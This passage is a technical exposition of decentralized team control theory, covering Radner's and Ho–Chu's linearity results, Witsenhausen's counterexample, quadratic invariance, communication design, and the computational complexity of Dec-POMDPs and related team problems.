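Each term is the slope when controller i alone changes its law, and that slope is zero because γ is person-by-person optimal. A convex function with zero slope at 0 has its minimum there, so γ′ cannot have a lower cost than γ.

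The remaining step is to find a linear policy that is person-by-person optimal. As in the two-room house, the best reply to linear laws is linear, so the designer only has to solve a set of linear equations for the gains. Best replies to linear laws are also linear in Witsenhausen's problem, but the expected cost there isn't convex, so a linear policy can be person-by-person optimal without being optimal overall.

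The argument also requires a smooth cost. Suppose two controllers who observe nothing choose numbers u₁ and u₂, and the cost is (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)² + 2|u₁ − u₂|. This cost is convex but not differentiable where u₁ = u₂. At u₁ = u₂ = 0 the cost is 2. If only one controller moves to a small positive ε, the cost rises to 2 + ε², even though it would fall to 0 if both moved to 1.

Radner's general version, for smooth convex costs that need not be quadratic, includes a finiteness condition that fails in some applications. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), Krainak and colleagues later replaced it with weaker conditions. The cost need not be convex in every outcome. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) gives an example in which it is non-convex in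 a tenth of outcomes. The controllers can't distinguish these from far more common outcomes in which the cost is strongly convex, and the average cost over the outcomes they can't distinguish is convex.

### Ho and Chu's subtraction

In 1972, Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu extended the result to dynamic teams by proving that an LQG problem with a partially nested information structure has a unique optimal policy, which is linear. Their proof converts the dynamic team into a static one.

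Consider two units that take turns heating one room. The initial deviation x has mean zero and variance 1, and so do the reading errors v₁ and v₂, which are independent of x and of each other. Unit 1 reads y₁ = x + v₁ and warms the room by u₁. Unit 2 then reads y₂ = x + u₁ + v₂, also receives y₁, and warms the room by u₂. The cost is

(x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

Unit 2's reading depends on unit 1's action, so the team is dynamic. But unit 2 knows y₁ and unit 1's agreed law, so it can compute u₁ and subtract it:

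s = y₂ − u₁ = x + v₂.

The corrected reading s doesn't depend on any action. Given y₁, unit 2 can compute s from y₂ or y₂ from s, so it can carry out the same policies whether it uses (y₁, y₂) or (y₁, s). In terms of y₁ and s, the team is static and its cost is the same convex quadratic as before, so Radner's theorem applies.

The conditions for the best replies are

u₁ = −½(E₁x + E₁u₂) and u₂ = −½(E₂x + u₁),

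where E₁x = y₁/2 and E₂x = (y₁ + s)/3. Taking unit 1's estimate of the second equation and substituting it into the first gives u₁ = −y₁/6, and then u₂ = −y₁/12 − s/6. Since s = y₂ + y₁/6, the law in terms of the actual readings is

u₂ = −y₁/9 − y₂/6.

The expected cost is 7/12, or 0.583, compared with 1 if neither unit acts. If unit 2 doesn't receive y₁, the best linear pair has a cost of 0.622, and neither theorem shows whether a nonlinear pair could do better.

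Partial nestedness also removes the incentive for signaling, as *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems* (2017) points out. Signaling unit 1's reading to unit 2 through the room temperature would not help, because unit 2 already has that reading.

Knowing an earlier action isn't always a substitute for knowing the reading behind it. In the example, u₁ = −y₁/6 reveals y₁, but if unit 1 had two readings, a linear law couldn't reveal both through one action. Yüksel's *Stochastic Nestedness and Information Analysis of Tractability in Decentralized Control* describes how a controller can use the infinitely many digits of a real number to convey them anyway. A unit that wants to warm the room by 2.5 degrees and has a private reading of 7.314 could warm it by 2.50007314 degrees. Placing the reading in later digits makes the disturbance as small as the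 designer likes, so the cost can come arbitrarily close to what full sharing would give. The scheme fails if even slight noise affects the observed action.

### The step that fails in the counterexample

In Witsenhausen's problem, controller 2 reads y = x0 + u1 + v. It knows controller 1's law but not the law's input, x0, so it can't compute u1 and subtract it from y. The reading it acts on therefore depends on controller 1's law.

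The cost k²u1² + (x0 + u1 − u2)² is convex in the two actions, but the proof of convexity in the control laws fails because controller 2's reading depends on controller 1's action. Averaging two laws for controller 1 changes that reading, and controller 2's action at the new reading need not be the average of its actions at the two old ones. Mahajan and colleagues describe controller 1 as designing a measurement channel as well as controlling the system. The optimal expected cost is concave in the channel, so a signaling incentive usually makes the problem nonconvex.

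### Witsenhausen's static reduction

Witsenhausen found another way to make dynamic teams static in 1988, and it works for his counterexample too. It leaves the laws alone and changes the probabilities. Let φ be the density of a standard Gaussian. Given the state x1, the reading y has density φ(y − x1), and

φ(y − x1) = φ(y) · exp(x1y − x1²/2).

The expected cost is therefore

J = E[ (k²(x1 − x0)² + (x1 − u2)²) · exp(x1y − x1²/2) ],

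where the expectation now treats y as a standard Gaussian that is independent of x0. The controllers' observations no longer depend on any action, so the team is static. The effect of controller 1's action is now in the exponential factor, which weights each reading by how much more likely the action makes it. If controller 1 moves the room to 4 degrees, a reading of 4 gets a weight of about 2,981 and a reading of 0 a weight of about 0.0003.

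According to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, recent work showed that Witsenhausen's condition for this step is the discrete-time form of Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for changing the probabilities of random processes. The method requires each observation to have a density with respect to one fixed reference distribution, whatever the earlier actions were. It always works when the observations take countably many values, but it can fail when a controller sees an earlier action exactly, because the observation then has all its probability at a single point that moves with the action.

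Ho and Chu's reduction transforms the observations and leaves the cost function unchanged, as *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* notes. Witsenhausen's reduction changes the cost, and the new cost is no longer convex in the actions. For example, when x0 = y = u2 = 0 and k² has its benchmark value of 0.04, the weighted cost is 1.04 · x1² · exp(−x1²/2). This is 0 at x1 = 0, 0.563 at x1 = 2 and 0.006 at x1 = 4. The value at the midpoint, x1 = 2, is far above the average of the other two, which is impossible for a convex function.

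This alone doesn't show that the *team problem* is non-convex, since averaging over outcomes can restore convexity, as it does in Yüksel and Saldi's example. They use a theorem about the cost averaged over everything that isn't common knowledge to infer non-convexity from the exponential factor. That step has a gap, because for constant actions the weights average to 1 and the averaged cost is an ordinary convex quadratic.

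Their conclusion is still correct, and it can be proved from another of their theorems. A team problem is convex exactly when its static reduction is, because the reduction preserves every pair of laws and its cost. If the counterexample were convex, the cost after controller 2's best reply would be convex in controller 1's law. But this fails even among linear laws, because canceling half the deviation has a higher cost than the average of the costs of canceling all of it and none of it.

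Mahajan and colleagues consider the reduction of little practical use for finding an optimal law, because researchers know very little about solving static teams outside the LQG case. The reduction is more useful in proofs, and *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies* (2017) uses it to show that optimal policies exist in a class of teams that includes the counterexample.

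### Nothing worth signaling

Partial nestedness requires controllers to pass on real numbers exactly, which no physical channel can do. Yüksel therefore looked for weaker conditions under which linear laws remain optimal. Under one of them, *stochastic nestedness*, the later controller need not know the earlier one's reading, provided that reading would give it no new information about the state.

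Suppose unit 2 reads the initial temperature with some error, and unit 1 receives only a copy of that reading with extra noise added. Unit 2 doesn't know unit 1's copy, but its own reading is better, so unit 1 can't tell it anything new about the temperature. Yüksel proved that the optimal laws of such an LQG team are linear, provided that unit 2 also learns unit 1's actions and that unit 1 receives all its information at the start. If unit 2 didn't learn those actions, unit 1 would have a reason to signal what it was going to do next.

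Yüksel and Saldi broaden the idea by calling a structure stochastically partially nested if some static reduction leaves the cost function unchanged. In their example, two controllers each regulate a separate state, and both affect a third state that both can observe. The controllers could communicate through this third state, so the structure is nonclassical. However, the third state doesn't enter the cost, and each controller already has a better reading of its own state than the other does. The optimal policy is linear, and the problem splits into two ordinary LQG problems.

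### Searching for the best linear controller

A designer might use only linear laws even if nonlinear ones could do better. In Witsenhausen's problem, the search for the best linear law still has two local minima. *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control* (Rotkowitz and Lall, 2005) identifies a condition that rules out such difficulties.

Let the vector y contain all the readings and u all the actions. Then

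y = d + Gu and u = Ky,

where d is what the sensors would read if nobody acted, G describes how actions affect readings, and K is the controller. For systems that run over time, G and K are linear rules with memory rather than plain matrices. The information structure limits K to a set S. If controller 2 can't see reading 1, for example, every K in S has a zero in row 2, column 1.

The performance depends on K through the inverse of I − GK, which makes the search non-convex. Control theorists avoid the inverse by changing variables. Solving the two equations for u gives

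u = Qd, with Q = K(I − GK)⁻¹.

Like Ho and Chu's corrected reading s, the vector d excludes the effects of the controllers' own actions. The whole system's response to disturbances is P₁₁ + P₁₂QP₂₁, where the matrices P describe the system. This is a constant plus a linear function of Q, so any norm of it is convex in Q. After choosing Q, the designer can recover K = Q(I + GQ)⁻¹. The remaining difficulty is that K must belong to S, and the corresponding set of Qs may not be convex.

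The set S is *quadratically invariant* under G if KGK belongs to S for every K in S. In that case, the condition "K is in S" is equivalent to "Q is in S", which is a linear constraint, and the whole search is convex. To see why, expand the inverse as a series:

Q = K + KGK + KGKGK + …

The first two terms are in S by assumption. For the third, K + KGK is also in S, so (K + KGK)G(K + KGK) is in S by the same assumption. This product expands to KGK + 2KGKGK + (KGK)G(KGK). The first and last terms are in S, so KGKGK is too. Later terms follow in the same way, and the reverse direction uses the same series with the signs changed. Rotkowitz and Lall prove that the series converges for a broad class of systems. For an unstable system, their method also needs an initial controller in S that is itself stable and stabilizes the system.

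Lessard and Lall (2013), in *Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis*, proved the converse: under mild technical conditions, the set of Qs is convex *only* if S is quadratically invariant. The set contains 0, so if it is convex, it also contains αQ for every Q in the set and every α between 0 and 1. The controller for αQ is αK(I − (1 − α)GK)⁻¹. Dividing it by α keeps it in S, and the result approaches Q as α approaches 0, so Q must also be in S. *Unified Approach to Convex Robust Distributed Control given Arbitrary Information Structures* (2017) gives the corresponding result for finite-horizon problems.

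#### One that passes and one that fails

Return to the two units that take turns. Action 1 shifts reading 2 by the same amount, and there are no other effects, so G has a single 1 in row 2, column 1 and zeros elsewhere. If unit 2 receives both readings, the allowed controllers are

u₁ = a y₁ and u₂ = c y₁ + b y₂,

with three free numbers. Here KGK has only one nonzero entry, ab, in row 2, column 1. Unit 2 may use reading 1, so that entry is allowed and the condition holds. In terms of the corrected readings,

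u₁ = a d₁ and u₂ = (c + ab) d₁ + b d₂.

Since c is free, c + ab can take any value, so the designer can choose the three coefficients of Q separately. The cost is a convex quadratic in these coefficients. The optimum found earlier has coefficients −1/6, −1/12 and −1/6. Setting c = −1/12 − 1/36 = −1/9 gives the law for the actual readings.

If unit 2 no longer receives reading 1, c must be 0. The condition then fails because KGK has the entry ab in a position where K must be 0. The coefficient of d₁ in u₂ must equal ab. Taking a = b = 1 gives the coefficients (1, 1, 1), with the product in the middle, and a = b = −1 gives (−1, 1, −1). Their average, (0, 1, 0), is not allowed because the product of two zeros is not 1. The allowed set is therefore a curved surface, and a search along it can stop at a point that isn't optimal.

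Witsenhausen's problem has this same G and restriction on K. Its two linear minima come from the product of the two gains.

When S only specifies which controllers see which readings, Rotkowitz and Lall reduce the condition to a finite list of checks. Whenever controller k sees reading i, action j affects reading i, and controller j sees reading l, controller k must also see reading l. With ten readings and ten actions, this takes 10,000 checks. The condition fails if every controller sees only its own subsystem's readings and any subsystem affects another. Other kinds of sets can also satisfy the condition. For example, the set of symmetric controllers is quadratically invariant under a symmetric G, because KGK is then symmetric.

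### Messages must keep up with effects

In a network, controllers may eventually learn everything, but with delays. Rotkowitz, Cogill and Lall, in *A Simple Condition for the Convexity of Optimal Control over Networks*, use two kinds of delay. The transmission delay t(k, l) is the time before controller k can use readings from subsystem l. The propagation delay p(i, j) is the time before an action at subsystem j affects the readings at subsystem i. Quadratic invariance holds exactly when

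t(k, i) + p(i, j) + t(j, l) ≥ t(k, l) for all i, j, k and l.

The left side is the total delay along an indirect route, in which information from subsystem l reaches controller j, whose action affects subsystem i, whose readings reach controller k. The condition requires this route to take at least as long as the direct message from l to k. If messages already take the fastest available route through the network, it is enough that p(i, j) ≥ t(i, j) for every pair, meaning that information travels between controllers at least as fast as the effects of their actions. This simpler condition is also necessary when each controller can use its own readings immediately.

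In the two-room house, an adjustment at noon changes the unit's own room by one o'clock and the neighboring room by two o'clock, so the propagation delay between the rooms is two hours. The condition holds if the units exchange readings with a delay of one or two hours. It fails with a delay of three hours, because unit 2 measures the effect of unit 1's action an hour before it receives the reading that action was based on. Unit 1 can then send information to unit 2 sooner by changing the temperature than by sharing its readings. The condition also fails if the units never exchange readings, since the transmission delay is then infinite.

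For aircraft flying in formation, Rotkowitz and colleagues assume that disturbances travel at the speed of sound. Radio signals travel much faster, so finding the best linear controller is a convex problem wherever the aircraft are, as long as they can all exchange data.

Slow computation relaxes the condition. Suppose controller j needs time c(j) to process readings before using them, but can forward the raw readings immediately. This delays its actions but not its messages. The requirement becomes p(i, j) + c(j) ≥ t(i, j), where t(i, j) now includes only the time in transit.

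### What the condition leaves open

Quadratic invariance concerns the search for the best linear controller, and whether it holds does not depend on the cost. For restrictions on which controller sees which reading, Rotkowitz proved that quadratic invariance is equivalent to partial nestedness wherever Ho and Chu's framework applies. When an LQG problem of this kind is quadratically invariant, its best linear controller is therefore optimal among all controllers, including nonlinear ones. With other costs, a nonlinear controller may do better, as in Stoorvogel's example of limiting the highest peak. That example is quadratically invariant, as is every problem with a single, fully informed controller.

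A problem can also fail the test even though linear laws are optimal for it, as the counterexample does in some cases. Lessard and Lall point to problems in which different Qs lead to the same overall behavior, so the set of achievable behaviors can be convex even when the set of Qs isn't. A suitable transformation can turn such a problem into one that passes the test.

A convex problem can still be very large. In the two-room house with readings exchanged two hours late, the linear laws for one day contain 1,106 weights in total, and those for a week contain 56,114. Over an unlimited horizon, the optimal Q may give weight to readings of every age, and the resulting controller may have to store many numbers. If the designer limits memory, the theorem no longer applies, because the controllers within the limit don't form a linear space. The sum of two controllers that each store one number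 may need to store two. Dynamic programming can produce smaller controllers, but it needs a summary that every controller can use.

### Choosing what to communicate

The theorems so far take the information structure as given. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) lets the designer choose part of it. The controllers in an LQG problem start with basic sharing that is already partially nested, and they can also send additional readings or past actions. The designer seeks to minimize the sum of control and communication costs.

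Sharing more information can destroy partial nestedness. Suppose unit 1's action does not affect anything unit 2 observes. Partial nestedness then does not require unit 2 to have unit 1's readings. If unit 1 shares the action but not the readings behind it, the action affects what unit 2 knows, and the structure becomes nonclassical.

You and Zhang exclude this with two conditions. Controllers must not share or later use actions that have no effect on the state, and every action that affects the state must also affect at least one other controller's next observation. If both hold, the information structure stays partially nested under every communication plan fixed in advance, and some linear control law is optimal. They construct examples in which dropping either condition makes the optimal law nonlinear.

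Without the ban on sharing useless actions, an optimal policy may not exist. For instance, a controller could encode its reading in an action a millionth as large, which would add very little to the cost. It could always shrink the action further, so the cost would approach a limit without reaching it.

For each plan, You and Zhang compute the optimal laws from Riccati equations, which are matrix versions of the backward recursion for the heated room. Their worked example has two controllers and two time steps. Each controller learns the other's reading one step late unless the other sends it immediately, which adds 0.2 to the cost. Each of the four possible messages can be sent or not, so there are 16 plans. In the best plan, controller 1 sends its reading at the first step and controller 2 at the second. The total cost is 46.347, including 0.4 for communication. At the second step, both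 laws depend almost entirely on the newest readings, which have weights of about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with at most 0.006 for the first step's readings.

The controllers could also decide what to send as they go. But if a decision depends on a private reading, sending or withholding a message itself reveals something about that reading, and partial nestedness may fail again. The formulation by You and Zhang restores a workable dynamic program by requiring these decisions to depend only on common information and earlier communication choices.

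Fixing the plan in advance avoids this problem, but there are many plans to compare because each optional message doubles their number. In one of You and Zhang's larger test cases, three controllers each have one optional message at each of seven steps, which gives 2^21 = 2,097,152 plans.

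## How hard the computation is

Where no theorem guarantees a linear optimum, a designer has to search among policies. Suppose two controllers each make five decisions, choosing between two actions each time, and each receives one of two possible observations between decisions. The number of observation sequences a controller could have seen doubles from 1 at its first decision to 16 at its fifth, so it has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible histories. Its past actions don't add to this count, because under a deterministic policy they follow from its observations. Each controller therefore has 2^31 deterministic policies, and the pair has 2^62 joint policies, or about 4.6 × 10^18. A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would take about 146 years to try them all. With a sixth decision, the pair would have about 8.5 × 10^37 joint policies.

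The number of policies alone doesn't make the problem hard. A single controller that received both observations and chose both actions would have 341 observation histories, four joint actions and 2^682 policies, far more than the team has. But it could use backward induction, which finds the best action after each history separately. There are 69,905 histories of observations and actions, so comparing the four joint actions after each one takes 279,620 evaluations. The team can't divide its problem this way, because each controller must act the same way in all situations that it can't tell apart. Complexity theory can show whether some other method could still solve the team's problem efficiently.

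### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no questions, such as whether any policy has an expected reward of at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard in general, because its value answers the question for every K. They measure an algorithm's worst-case running time against the length n of the input, which for a Dec-POMDP consists mainly of the tables of probabilities and rewards. Five classes of problems matter here:

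- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For a map-coloring problem, the certificate is the colored map.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
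- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
- NEXP is the exponential version of NP. Its certificates may be exponentially long, and checking them may take exponential time.

Each class contains all the earlier ones. A *reduction* is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be reduced to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

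Nobody has proved that P differs from NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, calls this question the biggest open problem in mathematics. But theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and NEXP contains EXP, so no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

### One observation and one action each

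*Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) begins with a team problem that has no dynamics. Each of two controllers observes a number between 1 and N, and all pairs of numbers are equally likely. Each then chooses one of M actions, and a table gives the cost for every combination of observations and actions. The problem is NP-complete even when M is four, every cost is 0 or 1, and the question is whether the team can keep the cost at 0 for every pair of observations.

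Map coloring shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose two controllers each observe a country on a map and name one of three colors. The cost is 1 if they observe the same country and name different colors, or observe neighboring countries and name the same color. To keep the cost at zero for every pair of countries, both controllers must use the same coloring, and it must give neighbors different colors. They can do this exactly when three colors are enough for the map, and deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete.

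A single controller that saw both countries would never incur a cost. It could name red twice if the countries were the same, and red and blue if they were different. This works even if the map has four countries that all border one another and so can't be colored with three colors. The single controller's two answers only have to be compatible with each other, whereas the separated controllers need answers that are compatible across the whole map.

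Neither controller can signal to the other here, so the team is static. Radner's theorem on static teams doesn't apply because it requires a convex cost, and an arbitrary table of costs for separate actions has no such structure.

### The discrete Witsenhausen problem

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis then consider a version of Witsenhausen's problem in which every quantity is an integer. The input specifies the probability of each initial state and noise value, and the weight on the final error. The question is whether some pair of laws has an expected cost of at most B. Ho and Chang had examined this version in 1980 and explained why the most natural algorithms fail. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-complete.

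Their reduction makes the weight on the final error so large that controller 2 must always recover x1 exactly. Controller 1 then has to prevent any two different values of x1 from producing the same reading. Suppose the initial state is either 0 or 10, and the noise is also either 0 or 10. If controller 1 leaves both states alone, a reading of 10 can come from either one. If it moves both up by 1, a reading of 11 can come from either one. If it moves just one of them up by 1, all four possible readings are different. With this noise, controller 1 must therefore shift the two states by different amounts.

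Other noise distributions force the shifts to be equal. With noise values of 0, 8, 9, 11 and 12, controller 2 can tell the two states apart if their shifts are equal, but not always if the shifts differ by 1 or 2. A control problem can therefore encode a list of "same" and "different" constraints through the choice of noise.

The constraints encode a form of three-dimensional matching. The input is a set S with m elements and a collection of n three-element subsets of S. The question is whether one can divide the subsets into three groups so that no two subsets in the same group overlap and the first group covers all of S. The reduction creates 3n equally likely initial states, one for each element of each subset. The noise forces the three states that belong to one subset to have equal shifts, and states that represent the same element in different subsets to have different shifts.

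At most one state per element can then stay in place, so controller 1 must move at least 3n − m states. The limit B allows exactly that many moves of one unit each, so the only possible shifts are −1, 0 and 1, which label the three groups. Exactly m states stay in place, one for each element of S, so the subsets with shift 0 cover S. An algorithm for the control problem would therefore also solve the matching problem.

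### Approximating the optimal cost

An NP-complete problem can still have a fast algorithm that comes close to the optimum. Some versions of three-dimensional matching, for example, have one that stays within a factor of about 4/3. In *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem*, Olshevsky (2019) used a reduction from graph coloring to prove that the discrete Witsenhausen problem has no such algorithm unless P = NP.

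Olshevsky assigns an initial state xᵢ to each of the n vertices of a graph. For every edge between vertices i and j, the noise can equal (xᵢ − xⱼ)/2 or its negative. Both states can then produce the same reading, their midpoint, so controller 1 must give neighboring vertices different shifts. He avoids accidental collisions by choosing widely spaced initial states from a set in which no two different sums of four members are equal.

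The shifts are now colors, and controller 1's effort is their mean square. For a triangle, the best shifts are 0, 1 and −1, which give an effort of 2/3. Graphs that need more colors require larger shifts, so approximating the optimal cost gives information about the minimum number of colors, which is very hard to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of n^(2−ε) of the optimum, for any ε > 0. This holds even when all initial states are equally likely and there are at most n² equally likely noise values.

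Olshevsky also gives a polynomial-time algorithm with a guaranteed approximation factor. The factor is the number of initial states cubed times the number of noise values to the fourth power, and it can be as large as n^11 in these examples. For n = 100, n^1.9 is about 6,300 and n^11 is 10^22, so the true limit of approximation lies in a very wide range. When the variables are Gaussian, Grover, Park and Sahai's lattice strategies stay within a factor of 8 of the optimum, but that guarantee doesn't apply to irregular distributions built to encode a graph.

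### Smooth costs

A continuous problem can be easier than its discrete counterpart. Linear programming, for example, takes polynomial time but becomes much harder when the variables must be integers. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis therefore also studied a team problem with a smooth cost. Each controller observes a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and chooses a number between 0 and 1. The cost function is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1, so changing the observations and actions by at most d changes the cost by at most d.

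An algorithm may look up the cost at any point and must compute the optimal expected cost to within ε. It is *uniformly polynomial* if one polynomial in 1/ε bounds its running time for all such cost functions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a uniformly polynomial algorithm exists if and only if P = NP.

The proof that a uniformly polynomial algorithm would imply P = NP converts an NP-hard discrete team problem into a smooth one. It divides the range of each observation into N intervals, one for each discrete observation. Inside an interval, the cost follows the discrete table, and it fades to zero at the edges to avoid jumps. A small penalty discourages actions that lie between the discrete ones. The smooth problem's optimum is 0 if the discrete team can avoid every cost, and 1/(20N⁴) if the team's lowest total cost is 1. Computing the optimum to within 1/(40N⁴) therefore answers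 the discrete question, and a uniformly polynomial algorithm could do this in polynomial time.

Conversely, if P = NP, an algorithm can look up the cost on a grid with spacing ε/8 and solve the resulting discrete problem in polynomial time. With ε = 0.1, the grid has 80⁴ points, or about 41 million. The costs at these points contain all the information needed for that accuracy, so the hard part is finding good rules from them. For a single controller with a smooth cost, dynamic programming on a grid can find such rules in time polynomial in 1/ε.

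### Many decisions

In 2002, Bernstein and colleagues determined the complexity of problems in which the controllers act repeatedly. They assumed that the horizon is smaller than the number of states. This assumption strengthens their hardness results, since the unrestricted problem is at least as hard, and keeps histories short enough for the upper bounds to hold.

| Model | Complexity |
|---|---|
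| MDP | P-complete |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP with two or more controllers | NEXP-complete |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis published the results for a single controller in 1987. A POMDP policy can also be an exponentially long table, but an algorithm never has to store all of it. It can follow one history to the end, compute the best continuation, record the value and reuse the memory for the next history. In a Dec-POMDP, controller 1's action after a given history must be good on average over everything controller 2 may have seen and done, so the algorithm cannot handle each history separately. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the problem is in NEXP by using the complete joint policy as the certificate. Writing down the policy and computing its expected reward both take at most exponential time.

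The Dec-MDP result means that the problem stays just as hard when the two controllers' observations together always reveal the state. This condition is weaker than it may seem, because any POMDP becomes a Dec-MDP if we add a second controller that sees the state but whose actions have no effect.

### The tiling reduction

Bernstein and colleagues prove NEXP-hardness by reduction from a tiling problem. The input is the side length n of a square board, a list of tile types, a list of which pairs of types may sit side by side, and a list of which pairs may sit one above the other. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill the whole board under these rules, with type 0 in the corner square (0, 0). Because the input gives n in binary, it takes only 11 digits to specify a side length of 1,024, which gives a board of 1,048,576 squares. The filled board that certifies a "yes" can therefore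 be exponentially longer than the input.

The Dec-MDP tests whether two controllers can answer questions about a valid board. Each square has an address made of bits, 20 of them when n = 1,024. The process runs through five phases:

1. *Select.* The process chooses one address position for each controller at random, and the value of the bit there. The state stores these two bits for later checks. Each controller sees the bit that belongs to the other's address, but doesn't know which of its own bits the state holds.
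2. *Generate.* Each controller receives the address of a random square, one bit at a time. The state doesn't store the other bits, because two complete addresses would require about 10^12 states, and the reduction has to produce a small model.
3. *Query.* Each controller names a tile type for its square.
4. *Echo.* Each controller repeats its address, one bit at a time. The team loses 1 point for a false bit at a stored position. Meanwhile, a small automaton compares the two addresses and determines whether the squares are the same, horizontally adjacent, vertically adjacent or apart.
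5. *Test.* The team loses 1 point if the named types break a rule. The types must match if the squares are the same, they must be type 0 if both squares are (0, 0), and they must be an allowed pair if the squares are adjacent.

For n = 1,024, this takes 44 steps. The automaton can detect adjacent squares without storing their addresses because adding 1 to a binary number follows a simple pattern. From right to left, any initial 1s become 0s, the first 0 becomes 1, and the remaining bits stay the same.

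If a valid tiling exists, the controllers can agree on it in advance, name the tiles it assigns to their squares, repeat their addresses correctly and never lose a point. It is harder to show that a team that never loses a point must have a valid tiling. All rewards are 0 or −1, so the expected total is 0 only if there is no chance of a penalty. A controller can't know which of its bits the state will check, so it must repeat all of them correctly.

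Next, consider a controller whose own address agrees with the one bit it sees of the other's. It can't rule out that both have the same square, so it must choose the tile the other would choose for that square. Bernstein and colleagues show that in all such cases the tile depends only on the square, not on which controller answers or which bit it saw, so the answers define a single tiling. Neighboring squares always share at least one address bit, so every neighboring pair can come up under these conditions. If the tiling broke a rule anywhere, the team would have some chance of a penalty.

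The query has to come before the echo. If the echo came first, both controllers would learn how their squares were related and could pick a suitable pair of tiles without having a valid tiling, just as a single controller could in the map example. Because the query comes first, each controller needs an answer for every square, and the answers must fit together across more than a million squares. The controllers never need to communicate, and no action can inform the other controller until both have named their tiles, so the hardness comes from coordinating in advance rather than from signaling.

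Bernstein and colleagues connect their result to earlier work on how decentralization raises complexity, including a 1991 paper by Babai, Fortnow and Lund about a verifier that questions several powerful provers separately. Because the provers can't coordinate their answers during the questioning, the verifier can check claims about exponentially large objects. The problems it can check this way are exactly those in NEXP.

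### Approximate policies and unlimited time

The tiling reduction also limits approximation. If we measure performance by points lost, the lowest expected loss is 0 when a valid tiling exists and positive otherwise. An algorithm that estimated this loss to within any constant factor would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second. It would solve the tiling problem, so it can't run in polynomial time.

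A guarantee in terms of absolute error fails for a similar reason. When n = 1,024, every possible run of the process has a probability of at least 1 in 1.8 × 10^15, so without a valid tiling the expected loss is at least about 5.7 × 10^−16. Raising each penalty from 1 point to 10^16 points adds only about 54 bits to each entry in the reward table. The best expected total is then 0 if a valid tiling exists and below −5 if none does, so an algorithm with an error of at most 2 could tell the two cases apart. The same adjustment works for every board size and every fixed error. But the difference between the two totals is tiny compared with the penalties, so this argument doesn't rule out algorithms whose error is a small fraction of the range of rewards.

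With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several criteria. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the result carries over to Dec-POMDPs, which include POMDPs as a special case. It also carries over to Dec-MDPs, because adding a controller that sees the state but has no influence turns a POMDP into a Dec-MDP.

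### Easier kinds of interaction

Many teams interact less closely than the worst case allows. Allen and Zilberstein classify Dec-MDPs in which each controller has its own local state. Suppose two rovers explore sites far apart on a planet. Neither affects the other's movements or measurements, but the value of one rover's samples depends on what the other collects. Transitions and observations are therefore independent, and only the reward connects the rovers. Finding the best joint policy is then NP-complete.

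The complexity drops because the rovers no longer need their histories. In the simplest version, rover 1 always knows its own local state, and its observations give it no information about rover 2. Once rover 2's policy is fixed, rover 1 faces an ordinary MDP and can use a Markov policy. With 10 local states and 20 decisions, that policy is a table with 200 entries, while a policy based on all possible histories would need more than 10^19. A pair of these short tables is a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Finding the best pair is still hard because the best table for each rover depends on the other's.

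If the total reward is the sum of what each rover earns alone, the problem splits into separate single-controller problems. But Allen and Zilberstein prove that Dec-MDPs with independent rewards are still NEXP-complete when the transitions and observations are not independent. In their version of the tiling problem, one controller's action changes the other's future state and therefore the rewards available to it.

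Decentralized control can be intractable even when controllers interact only occasionally. In one model, the controllers affect each other only through certain events, as when one robot can't finish a task until another has prepared the site. Each controller sees its own local state completely and has its own rewards, yet the problem is NEXP-complete if the number of these dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states. If it grows only logarithmically, the complexity falls to the level of NP-hard problems. The problem is also NEXP-complete when controllers interact only by changing which actions are available to one another. Some researchers had found these models easier to solve in experiments, which is compatible with a high worst-case complexity.

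### Stabilizing a linear system

Decentralized linear control can be hard even when there is no noise or cost function and the designer only wants to stabilize the system, so that any initial deviation dies out. Under static feedback, each controller multiplies its current reading by a fixed number and stores nothing. Rotkowitz and Lall cite a proof by Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis that finding a stabilizing decentralized law of this kind is NP-hard.

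A small example shows one source of difficulty. Suppose two subsystems follow

x₁(t+1) = a x₁(t) + 2x₂(t),
x₂(t+1) = −x₁(t) + b x₂(t),

where controller 1 sets a and controller 2 sets b by choosing the gain on its own reading. With a = 1.2 and b = −1.2, every two steps multiply both deviations by −0.56, so they die out. The same happens with a = −1.2 and b = 1.2. But with the average of these two designs, a = b = 0, every two steps multiply the deviations by −2, and they grow without limit.

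In this example, the system is stable only if ab lies between −3 and −1, so a and b must have opposite signs. The stabilizing designs therefore form two separate regions, and the designer must pick one. With many coupled subsystems, the right choice for one pair of controllers may depend on the choices for others. A single controller with both readings could avoid this choice by canceling both deviations in one step.

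### What "intractable" means for each problem

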